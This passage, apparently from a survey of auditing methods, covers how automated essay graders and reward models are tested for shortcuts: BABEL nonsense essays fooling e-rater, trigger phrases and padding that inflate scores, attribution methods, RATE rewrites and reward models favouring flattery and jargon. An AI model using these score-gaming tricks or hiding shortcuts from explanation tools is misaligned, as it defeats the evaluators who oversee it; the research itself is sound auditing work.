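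The forest does respond to x₂, but only for combinations of feature values that almost never occur, so the result isn't quite a false alarm for an auditor. The response may be harmless when nobody can produce those combinations. It matters more in a model that grades essays, because students choose what to write and can learn which strange essays score well.

One remedy is to give each input a new value that fits its other features, for instance by shuffling word counts only among essays with the same number of sentences. This avoids impossible essays but brings back the redundancy problem. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, a feature's importance is then multiplied by the share of its variation that the other features can't predict. If word count and sentence count correlate at 0.95, that share is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. A grader that scored only on word count would seem to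 depend on it about a tenth as much as under ordinary shuffling. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain, but that again means testing a new model.

With text, it helps to compare a deletion with control deletions. If deleting a sentence that contains a statistic lowers an essay's score by 0.4, and deleting other sentences of the same length lowers it by 0.3 on average, only about 0.1 of the drop is specific to that sentence.

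### Nonsense essays and the older graders

The best-known ablation test of essay graders used essays that keep the surface features of good academic writing but have no meaning. Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates produced them with the BABEL Generator, a program they built in 2014 that turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that he wanted to answer the claim that only expert writers, not students, could fool grading software.

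Perelman (2020) recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that his team needed only four weekly meetings to fool all four scoring engines it could access. One was e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service used alongside human raters for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The team got access to it by paying for online practice tests. Another company, Pearson, refused access to its engine.

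E-rater gave all 38 scored practice essays at least 4 out of 6, and 16 of them got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. The four shortest essays, all under 540 words, were the only ones to get a 4. Since none of the essays meant anything, better arguments can't explain why the long ones scored higher, so the pattern is stronger evidence that e-rater relies on length than a correlation in real essays would be.

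A grader that gives nonsense a high score doesn't need meaning to give a high score, but it may still use meaning when it grades ordinary essays. For example, a grader that took the larger of polish and substance would also reward BABEL's nonsense. E-rater's published design makes it hard to argue that it responds to meaning in ordinary essays. The 2014 version combined nine measurements, including grammatical errors, sentence variety and the sophistication of the vocabulary, in a linear regression. Two were called "development" and "organization", but according to Perelman, e-rater calculated them from the number and average length of an essay's sections.

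ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor replied with a much larger test and a detector for BABEL essays in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and confirmed that the 2014 engine gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new measures, including one for coherence, gave somewhat lower scores, which they still considered much higher than deserved. They also noted that in high-stakes tests, when e-rater and a human rater disagree widely, the essay goes to further human raters and ETS typically discards the e-rater score.

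Their detector used e-rater's measurements and separated BABEL essays from real ones without error on 41,260 test essays. This was easy because the vocabulary scores of BABEL essays didn't overlap with those of real essays. The detector flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human raters had given all but one of these a 1 or no valid score.

Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". He argued that students can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, which the detector almost certainly won't catch. He also noted that the 2016 engine still gave moderate to high scores to the essays it could now flag. On a task that asked students to compare two sources, nearly all of the nonsense essays got a 5.

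Perelman seems right that the scoring model still relies on the same features, because the detector only recognises one generator's style and doesn't change the scoring formula. It is less clear how much ordinary students could gain from this. Cahill and colleagues cite an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms and left 80% to 90% of the scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Neither side tested students who had trained themselves to write this way.

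Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, made smaller and more varied changes. They took 2,600 student responses from the ASAP collection and altered up to 25% of each. They added song lyrics, speeches, false statements or repeated sentences, or deleted the beginning, the end or random lines. They also introduced grammatical errors, substituted ill-fitting synonyms or reordered sentences. In addition, they submitted BABEL essays. The five scorers they tested all predate today's LLM graders.

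| Scorer | After adding, deleting or modifying text | Average for BABEL essays on one task, scale 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM-MoT, a neural network | Fell for about 90% of responses | 2.5 |
| EASE, based on hand-built measurements | Rose for about 80% of responses, usually by little | 4.4 |
| SkipFlow, a neural network with coherence features | Changed little | 2.0 |
| Memory-Nets, which compares responses with graded examples | Rose for about half | 4.0 |
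| BERT, an early language model with added features | Mostly fell after deletions | 5.6 |

EASE raised its score for 83% of the responses with added grammatical errors. The BERT scorer gave nonsense the highest marks, although its designers built it to detect shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays. This suggests that defending a grader against some tricks may not protect it against others.

Kabra and colleagues consider LSTM-MoT the best of the five because it lowered its scores so consistently, but a scorer could do that just because the altered responses looked odd. Comparing relevant and irrelevant additions is more informative, since both interrupt the student's text. The scorers treated the two much the same, so they probably weren't checking relevance. They generally scored responses with added true statements a little higher than those with added false ones, though.

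In a survey of 200 people, 92% of those who judged responses with added song lyrics rated them below the originals, but only 69% of those who judged responses with shuffled sentences did. A grader that doesn't score a response lower when its sentences are shuffled therefore makes a mistake that many people also make.

### LLM graders on nonsense and off-topic answers

Newer graders don't all have the same weaknesses. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that an essay scorer built on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, was highly susceptible to duplicated text. According to Walsh and Ivan, pasting in a second copy of an essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

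Walsh and Ivan tried the same trick on their own company's grader, which uses GPT-5 models, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on its five-point scale. Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average, which was 3.12. Adding a stock sentence about approaching the situation in a respectful, non-judgmental way raised the average to 3.28. That sentence is relevant, but students could memorise it and use it in every answer.

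They also changed, deleted or inserted characters at random. At a rate of 30%, the average fell only to 2.98, although a person could barely read the text. The average fell to 2.24 at 40% and to 1.70 at 50%. The grader therefore seems to tolerate spelling mistakes, as its designers intended. The random errors were probably harder to decipher than students' real ones, so the test was, if anything, too severe.

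To test relevance, Walsh and Ivan shuffled the answers among the questions. Students had written every answer, so only the pairing was unusual. The average score fell to 1.69 when the new question assessed a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it assessed the same one. Only 13% of the same-skill mismatches received the lowest score. An answer about collaboration apparently earns some credit on any collaboration question, even if it doesn't address the situation described.

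Other LLM graders handled mismatched or scrambled material much worse. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, Šindelář and Bojar (2025) asked three fairly small models to rate answers from 0 to 100 using a source text. They shuffled the words of the answers or swapped in unrelated source texts, which should have brought the ratings close to zero.

| Grader | Original answers | Shuffled words or wrong source text |
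|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 83 | 33 |
| Mistral-7b | 62 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 13 |

Mistral's small drop may mean that it is bad at judging answers in general, not just scrambled text. It also rated experts' answers to experts' questions only about 11 points above other systems' answers.

Empty answers are a simpler test, which LLM graders usually pass. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a grader rejected more than 90% of inputs such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. But when the whole answer was the word "solution", the grader sometimes credited it with a correct justification taken from the reference material. If the prompt contains a reference solution, deleting the student's answer doesn't remove the correct answer from the input. An auditor could replace the reference solution with a wrong one and check whether the marks change to match,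 much as Jia and Wu moved their reward notes.

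## Importance scores for individual words and features

Attribution methods divide a single score among the input's parts, because an auditor can't test the effect of deleting every combination of cues. Each word of an essay, or each field of a job application, gets an attribution score. If an essay scores 4, an auditor might learn that "therefore" contributed 0.3 and that a misspelt word took away 0.1. Attribution scores don't directly measure how much the model relies on each part, because they depend on what the auditor compares the input with, and two methods can divide the same score differently.

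### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution scores use gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the model's score changes as one input increases slightly. Neural networks turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so this works for text too.

A feature's gradient can be zero even when that feature determined the score. Suppose a grader adds one point per 100 words, up to 400 words. Adding a word to a 600-word essay doesn't change its score, so the gradient for length is zero and length looks irrelevant, even though all four of the essay's points came from its length.

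Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input, the baseline, to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here F is the model's score, x is the input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. With a baseline of zero words, the gradient in the example is 0.01 for the first two-thirds of the path and zero after that. Its average over the whole path is 0.0067, and multiplying that by 600 words gives the four points credited to length.

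The shares always add up to the difference between the two scores. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, each input moves by (xᵢ − bᵢ) dα and changes the score by that distance times its gradient. Adding these changes over all inputs gives the change in the score for that step, and adding up the steps gives the whole change:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(b)

This guarantees that nothing is left over, but how useful the division is depends heavily on the baseline. If the auditor compares the 600-word essay with one of 400 words, length gets a share of zero, because the grader gives both essays the same score. Both results are correct, but each explains the score relative to a different baseline. For text, Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline and recommend checking that the model scores it close to zero.

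The points along the path aren't real essays either. No word lies halfway between all zeros and "patience", so the model may respond oddly there, as it may to an essay with words missing.

### Shapley values and duplicate features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a scoring model, an auditor adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order:

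φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

T runs over every set of features that doesn't include i, n is the number of features, and v(T) is the score when only the features in T are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the features can be added. Suppose a grader gives one point to a response that has headings, linking words or both. If a response has both, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so deleting them one at a time suggests that neither matters. When they are added in order, the first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Twenty features have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of orders.

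Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit for a score differently. Suppose a grader returns the lower of a content mark and a language mark, and an essay gets 1 for content and 3 for language. With a baseline of zero for both marks, integrated gradients give content all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

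Shapley values also require choosing how to compute v(T), because a model can't run on a partial input. Software fills in the unknown features with values from other inputs and averages the resulting scores. The *conditional* version uses only values that fit the known features, while the *interventional* version uses values from the whole collection, whether they fit or not.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much this matters with a model that uses one feature and ignores an exact copy of it. Suppose a grader is told whether each essay has more than 500 words and whether it is longer than a page. The grader gives 1 to essays with more than 500 words and 0 to the rest, ignoring page length. Half the essays have more than 500 words, and exactly those essays are longer than a page. Each long essay scores 1 and the average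 score is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected score, only word count known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected score, only page length known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected score, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Share for word count | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share for page length | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional version gives page length half the credit, because knowing that an essay is longer than a page reveals that it has more than 500 words. The interventional version changes page length while keeping the word count fixed, and the score stays the same. As a measure of reliance, the conditional version therefore falsely indicates that the model uses page length, and it halves the apparent role of word count.

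Even an inexact copy gets some credit. Under a formula in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), page length would still get 0.20 if only 90% of the essays longer than a page had more than 500 words. Its share would be zero only if the two features were unrelated.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate about "indirect influence", in which one side counts a feature as influential if it helps predict the features that the model uses. For instance, a hiring screen may never receive an applicant's ethnicity but may use a postcode correlated with it. Conditional Shapley values would give ethnicity some credit, which could help someone studying who is affected by the screen.

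The other objection concerns impossible inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version because the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data. In the example, the interventional version needs the score of an essay that has more than 500 words but fits on a page, which is the same problem as with the pregnant men. For an audit of reliance, the interventional version still seems the better choice, because the conditional version can credit a feature that never affects the score.

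Auditors also need to check which version their software uses. Janzing and colleagues point out that the original theory behind SHAP, a popular package for computing Shapley values, used the conditional version, but the software approximated it with the interventional one because that was easier to compute. They worried that later developers would make the package follow the theory more closely, mistaking this for an improvement.

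### Word scores in older essay graders

In 2021, Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients to study three neural essay scorers. They took 100 essays for each of the eight writing tasks in ASAP and used an empty essay as the baseline. The method attributed almost none of SkipFlow's score to anything after the first 30% of an essay. It attributed large shares of the memory network's score to words like "to", "of" and "are". For the BERT scorer, the attributions were concentrated on punctuation, common words and the markers that its software inserts into the text.

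To check whether these scores were meaningful, they deleted words from the essays, starting with the least important. The BERT scorer kept 95% of its agreement with human raters when a quarter of the words were gone, and the other two scorers could do so with even more removed. In an earlier paper on two of the scorers, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) reported that SkipFlow needed only 31% of the words on average to come within a point of its original score, while the memory network needed 51%.

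Deleting the 20% of words with the lowest attribution scores changed the memory network's marks by less than 1%, while deleting a similar number at random in an earlier experiment had lowered them by 20%. So the attribution scores contained information about which words mattered to the model.

Shuffling the sentences changed SkipFlow's scores by 10%, the memory network's by 2% and the BERT scorer's by 3%. About half of the scores that changed went up. These results are better evidence than the attribution scores that the scorers treat essays as bags of words, because shuffling changes the order of the text but keeps every word. Two expert raters who looked at 50 altered essays from each test agreed that the shuffled essays and those with deleted words should have lost marks.

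The scorers also gave credit for false statements. When an essay began with a claim such as "the world is flat", the claim's words received positive shares. In one example, adding the claim raised two of the three scores by one point out of 30 and left the third unchanged. Parekh and colleagues found that about 70% of the words in a false statement ranked among the top 20% of the essay's words when the statement came at the beginning, but only 30% did when it came at the end. The scorers therefore seem to have rewarded the words for their position rather than their falsehood. A true statement in the same place would have been a useful control.

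In nonsense essays from Perelman's BABEL generator, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" received negative shares, while "celebration" and "demonstration" received positive ones. Singla and his co-authors saw no evidence that complex words earn better scores from these models. These results seem to contradict Perelman's argument that graders reward obscure vocabulary, but they can't refute his claim about e-rater, his main target, because they come from other scorers. Parekh and colleagues also attribute the pattern to only one of their two scorers, and they used just 15 nonsense essays.

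Attribution was more useful for diagnosing a known problem. An automated search had produced short phrases that changed scores sharply. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship", for example, raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one task, by half the scale on average. Words in such phrases received about three times as much attribution as ordinary words. A detector trained on these patterns recognised altered essays with 94.3% accuracy, including essays with phrases it hadn't seen in training.

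### Newer graders

Some LLM graders' ratings depend on more than which words an answer contains. Besides shuffling words, Šindelář and Bojar replaced the question while keeping each answer intact. GPT-4.1-nano's average rating fell by 39 points out of 100 and Gemma's by 23, but Mistral's fell by only 5.

Difficult vocabulary seems to raise scores slightly, at least with one grader. Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite students' answers at different reading levels while keeping their meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions were also about seven words shorter, so they may have lost some content.

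Singla and his co-authors replaced the most and least important 10% of words with similar ones, and scores changed by only 2% to 10%. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, by contrast, swapping in synonyms reduced an LLM grader's reliability more than typos or extra words did. This drop in reliability may not be a defect, because some substitutions changed the answer's meaning or broke its grammar.

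These experiments changed the inputs instead of calculating attribution scores. Integrated gradients require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial LLM usually don't have. Calculating Shapley values requires only the model's outputs, but a great many of them.

One workaround is to explain a simpler model that imitates the scorer. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained six essay scorers based on DeBERTa, two for each of three school writing tasks: one for expression and one for conventions such as grammar. They described each response with 61 measurable features and trained a random forest to predict the scorer's marks from them. On new responses, the forests accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in those marks. Hemenway and Wolfe then calculated interventional Shapley values for the forests.

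For expression, features that matched the scoring rubric made up 90% to 95% of the importance among the top 15 features. For conventions, they made up only 12% to 18%. The conventions scorers might be rewarding the wrong things, but the low share could also come from how the features were measured and labeled. The grammar measures were crude, and a single researcher decided which features matched which part of the rubric.

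As Hemenway and Wolfe stress, the Shapley values also describe the forest, not the scorer it imitates. If the scorer relies on word count but the forest reproduces its marks from the number of sentences, the values will correctly attribute the forest's marks to the number of sentences, however closely those marks match the scorer's.

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for models that rated the quality of teachers' feedback in transcripts of maths lessons, treating each sentence as one feature. Removing the sentences with the highest Shapley rankings usually changed the ratings more than removing the sentences that language models had picked as most influential. This test suits Shapley values because they are also based on leaving parts out. It also doesn't show which properties of the sentences mattered, such as their length, their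 tone or the feedback they contained.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on their models with planted tags, stripes or blur. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. Feature attribution produced a map of the important pixels. Concept activation measured how strongly a prediction depended on a concept the user had defined with example images. Training-point ranking listed the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

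For feature attribution, they compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. They used a standard measure of visual similarity and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. A good method should score high when the model relies on the signal and low when it doesn't. Integrated gradients had these averages:

| Images | Model relies on the tag | Normal model shown the tag | Model relies on blur |
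|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

On the dog photographs, the maps matched the tag almost equally well whether or not the model used it, so an auditor would have learned almost nothing from seeing the tag highlighted. Guided backpropagation, another attribution method, was better at finding the tag (0.76 to 0.88) but also produced stronger false alarms (0.61 to 0.81). None of the four attribution methods found the blur reliably, even though the comparison assumed the auditor knew about it.

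An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues used such images to compare maps from models that relied on the tag with maps from normal models. With guided backpropagation, the maps were fairly similar (similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75), so an auditor would get little warning. With integrated gradients, they differed more (0.35 to 0.39), but a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so an auditor would have to guess what the difference meant.

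Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. It was less reliable at detecting blur, and tests of other concepts gave no sign of a problem. Training-point ranking had a similar limitation. The top training images for a tagged image included more tagged ones, but the auditor had to choose a tagged image and notice the pattern. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common quality check, even improved in the models that relied on a shortcut.

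They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
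| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who used concept activation and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the classifier.

The failure on blur suggests that importance scores may also fail on essay graders, because length and tone have no particular location in a text either. If a grader gives 0.01 points per word and the baseline is an empty essay, every word gets an importance score of 0.01 and none stands out. An auditor might conclude that the grade depends on the content of the whole essay. Giving the model a separate word-count feature would make its reliance on length visible, but most neural graders receive only the text.

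Planted words are easier to locate, but Bastings and colleagues found that an attribution method's success with their made-up tokens depended on the type of shortcut and on the method's settings. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* ran a similar test in 2025 with actors' names. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and these reviews made up 0.3% of the training data. Inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews cut the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model trained to classify the reviews, from 70% to 33%.

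The researchers then compared the attribution scores of the "negative" actor's name with those of random names in 1,000 positive reviews. Integrated gradients separated the two less well than LIME, which removes words from thousands of copies of a text and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. A new method that traced the decision through the model's internal components did at least as well as LIME. In all these comparisons the researchers already knew which name to check, but an auditor of a real grader would have to find it among all the other words in the text.

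*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that developers can also build a model that relies on a shortcut these explanations don't reveal.

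## Rewriting one attribute of a response at a time

To test whether a scoring model relies on length or tone, an auditor can have a language model make an answer longer or more cheerful, then compare the scores of the two versions. Rewriting is useful here because length and tone belong to the whole text and can't be deleted the way a name can. The method requires no access to the scoring model's internals and works for almost any attribute that can be described in words. The main difficulty is that language models tend to change more than the auditor asked for.

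### The average treatment effect

Such an audit tries to estimate the average treatment effect (ATE) of an attribute on the score:

ATE = average of [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ]

The effect of an attribute on an answer's score is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀), where x is the prompt, r is the model's score, y₁ is the answer with the attribute, and y₀ is the same answer without it. If an answer scores 2.0 with flattery and 1.5 without it, the effect is 0.5.

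The average treatment effect (ATE) depends on which answers the audit includes. Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words, up to 300 words. Lengthening a 200-word answer by 100 words raises its score by 1, but shortening a 500-word answer by 100 words does not change its score. The ATE of the extra 100 words is therefore 0.5 if half the answers are short, and 0.9 if 90% are. Reber and colleagues found that the effect on answers that already have an attribute can differ substantially from the effect on answers that lack it. An average can also hide a bias that appears only for some prompt topics.

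Ordinary data contain only one of the two versions of a response, so a language model has to write the other. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o, for example, to make a response more positive and change nothing else. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked. This is an off-target change, an unintended difference between the two members of a counterfactual pair. An auditor who compares the original with the rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of changing the attribute and correcting the typos.

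In one example, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original began with "It", was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", and the score rose to −5.6. The rewrite also fixed the typos, so the two-point increase may not be due to the change in first letter alone.

The error can make the attribute's estimated effect too small or too large. Suppose the attribute is worth *a* points, correct spelling is worth *c* points, and the rewriter always fixes the spelling. A misspelt answer with the attribute scores *a*, and its rewrite without the attribute scores *c*, so the estimated effect is *a* − *c*. A misspelt answer without the attribute scores 0, and its rewrite with the attribute scores *a* + *c*, so the estimated effect is *a* + *c*. The two errors cancel on average if the groups are equally large and equally misspelt, but not if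 most of the typos are in one group.

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues developed, removes this error by rewriting every answer twice. For an answer with the attribute, it works like this:

1. Ask the language model to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to put the attribute back into the rewritten answer.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.

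For an answer that starts without the attribute, the language model adds it and then removes it. The estimate is the average difference over all answers:

RATE = average of [ r(x, rewrite with the attribute) − r(x, rewrite without it) ]

The original's score no longer appears in the calculation. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the difference is (*a* + *c*) − *c* = *a*. When GPT-4o rewrote the film review to start with "It" again, the review still scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared.

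Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo fixes meet this condition if the rewriter makes them both when adding the attribute and when removing it. Rewriting for length can violate it, because the rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop facts when it shortens one. If those facts are worth *f* points, RATE gives *a* + *f*, and a reward model that only rewards information will seem to reward length.

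The other assumption is additivity, meaning that the off-target changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Suppose a reward model penalises a rude tone only in texts with typos. GPT-4o corrects the typos in both versions, so RATE finds no penalty, although the model does penalise rudeness in the original texts. RATE seems more likely to miss an effect this way with essay graders than with reward models, because students' essays contain many more mistakes than chatbot answers do.

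Some attributes also don't suit every text. Asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, GPT-4o produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues checked samples by eye and dropped datasets where this happened often.

### Testing the method with planted typos

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. The score should fall with typos but shouldn't depend on the first letter, so the true effect of the vowel should be close to zero. They repeated the test with more and more misspelt words and compared three estimates:

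- The naive estimate compares average scores of the original reviews that do and don't begin with a vowel.
- The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with its rewrite.
- RATE compares the two rewrites.

The naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero as the share of misspelt words grew. RATE stayed near zero.

They then used a sentiment classifier as the scoring model and measured how much length affected its scores. This effect should also be about zero. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed greatly as they did this. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate didn't change.

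These tests show that a second rewrite removes errors that the rewriter makes in both directions. They provide less evidence about errors that depend on the direction, because GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it changes the first letter, and extra facts in a longer review would probably not change a sentiment score much. RATE could therefore pass both tests and still mix the effect of length with the effect of information in a reward model that rewards both.

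### Flattery, padding and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrite to test whether reward models and LLM judges favour answers with five features:

- length, meaning extra words
- structure, such as lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims and little detail

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, and each answer was rewritten into two versions, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The scoring models were four open-weight reward models trained on the same collection of preference pairs, and three LLM judges that newer models have since replaced.

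Overall, the models favoured the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' conflict rate was above 50%.

Identifying a shortcut requires comparing how often a model favours a feature with how often people do. Reward models scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, so structure produced the fewest conflicts of any feature. The reward models favoured the jargon-heavy answer only 47.5% of the time, which looks almost neutral, but people preferred it just 20.9% of the time. LLM judges were worse than the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

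Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of a feature one answer in a pair had than the other, and correlated this difference with which answer was chosen. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people, who slightly preferred answers with less of these features, and +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to choose answers with more of them.

The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs whose rejected answer had the feature, conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

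Some of these results are hard to interpret because the rewrites also changed attributes they were not meant to change. For vagueness, one instruction asked for a broad overview and the other asked for more depth on the single most relevant point, so the two versions also differed in how much they covered. In the published example, the vague answer is divided under headings, while the specific one is ordinary prose. The reward models strongly prefer structure, which could explain why they favoured the vague answer even if vagueness itself had no effect.

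### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether edits that shouldn't matter make a reward model less confident in the better of two answers. Confidence here is the probability that the better answer wins, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula. If an edit lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.74, the fall for that pair is 0.06. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

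To check whether an average fall could be due to chance, they keep the size of each change but randomly flip its sign, and repeat this many times. If the edit had no systematic effect, confidence would rise about as often as it fell, so the real average should look much like the shuffled ones. The p-value is:

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random repetitions, and c is how many of them gave a result at least as large as the real one. Comparing each pair with its own edited version makes the test sensitive, because differences between easy and hard questions cancel out. Zang and colleagues also correct for running many tests at once.

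The experiment tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit, five to the prompt and five to the answers. The table shows how many models' confidence fell significantly on ordinary chat questions.

| Edit | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 |
| Random username after the prompt | 12 |
| Random web link after the prompt | 13 |
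| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 |
| Longer answers | 4 |
| Answers restructured with headings and lists | 9 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 20 |
| Translated answers | 22 |
| Translated and restructured answers | 11 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both prompt edits and answer edits, but in their detailed results for chat questions, only 15 models had at least one significant drop of each kind. Seven had significant drops only for answer edits, and four had none. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code.

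The results for usernames and web links are the easiest to interpret, because a random string after the question shouldn't affect which answer is better. Results for rewritten answers are harder to interpret. In the example of a lengthened answer, the original correctly gives Tuesday as the day on which the 23rd of a month falls, but the longer version gives Wednesday. A reward model *should* become less confident in the longer answer. If many of the rewrites contain such errors, some of the reported failures are false alarms.

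The test can also miss a feature that a model relies on, because it detects only falls in confidence. When the answers became longer, one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models became considerably more confident in the better answer (effect size 0.38), but the audit doesn't report this response to length as a problem. The test can also miss a bonus for length if an edit lengthens both answers equally, because the bonus then raises both scores by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same.

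Zang and colleagues also tested whether these falls affect training. They picked five reward models with small falls and five with large ones, and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on edited data. The larger a reward model's falls, the worse the language model trained on edited data did against its clean counterpart (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy after the edits was a much weaker predictor (−0.26, not significant). But there were only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to exaggerate a correlation.

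### How much of length bias is real

Researchers have long described reward models as biased towards long answers. Reber and colleagues argue that this "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons, which gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did across the reward models they tested. The company NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. When measured with RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared.

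Across eight randomly chosen published examples from ELI5, a collection of explanations from an internet forum, comparing originals with rewrites gives an average length effect of 0.019 on scores from a reward model called ArmoRM, while comparing the two rewrites of each answer gives 0.002. Four of the originals were short. Lengthening them raised their average score from 0.109 to 0.138, and shortening the longer versions again lowered it only to 0.134. Most of the gain remained, probably because the rewriter's prose was tidier. One of the originals, for example, began without a capital letter.

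Eight answers are too few to measure the effect, but they suggest how RATE could understate it. One original lists "smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. The version that GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened still explains this point in a full sentence. If a 100-word answer grows to 300 words and shrinks back only to 250, the two rewrites differ by 50 words instead of 200, and RATE's estimate of the effect will be correspondingly smaller.

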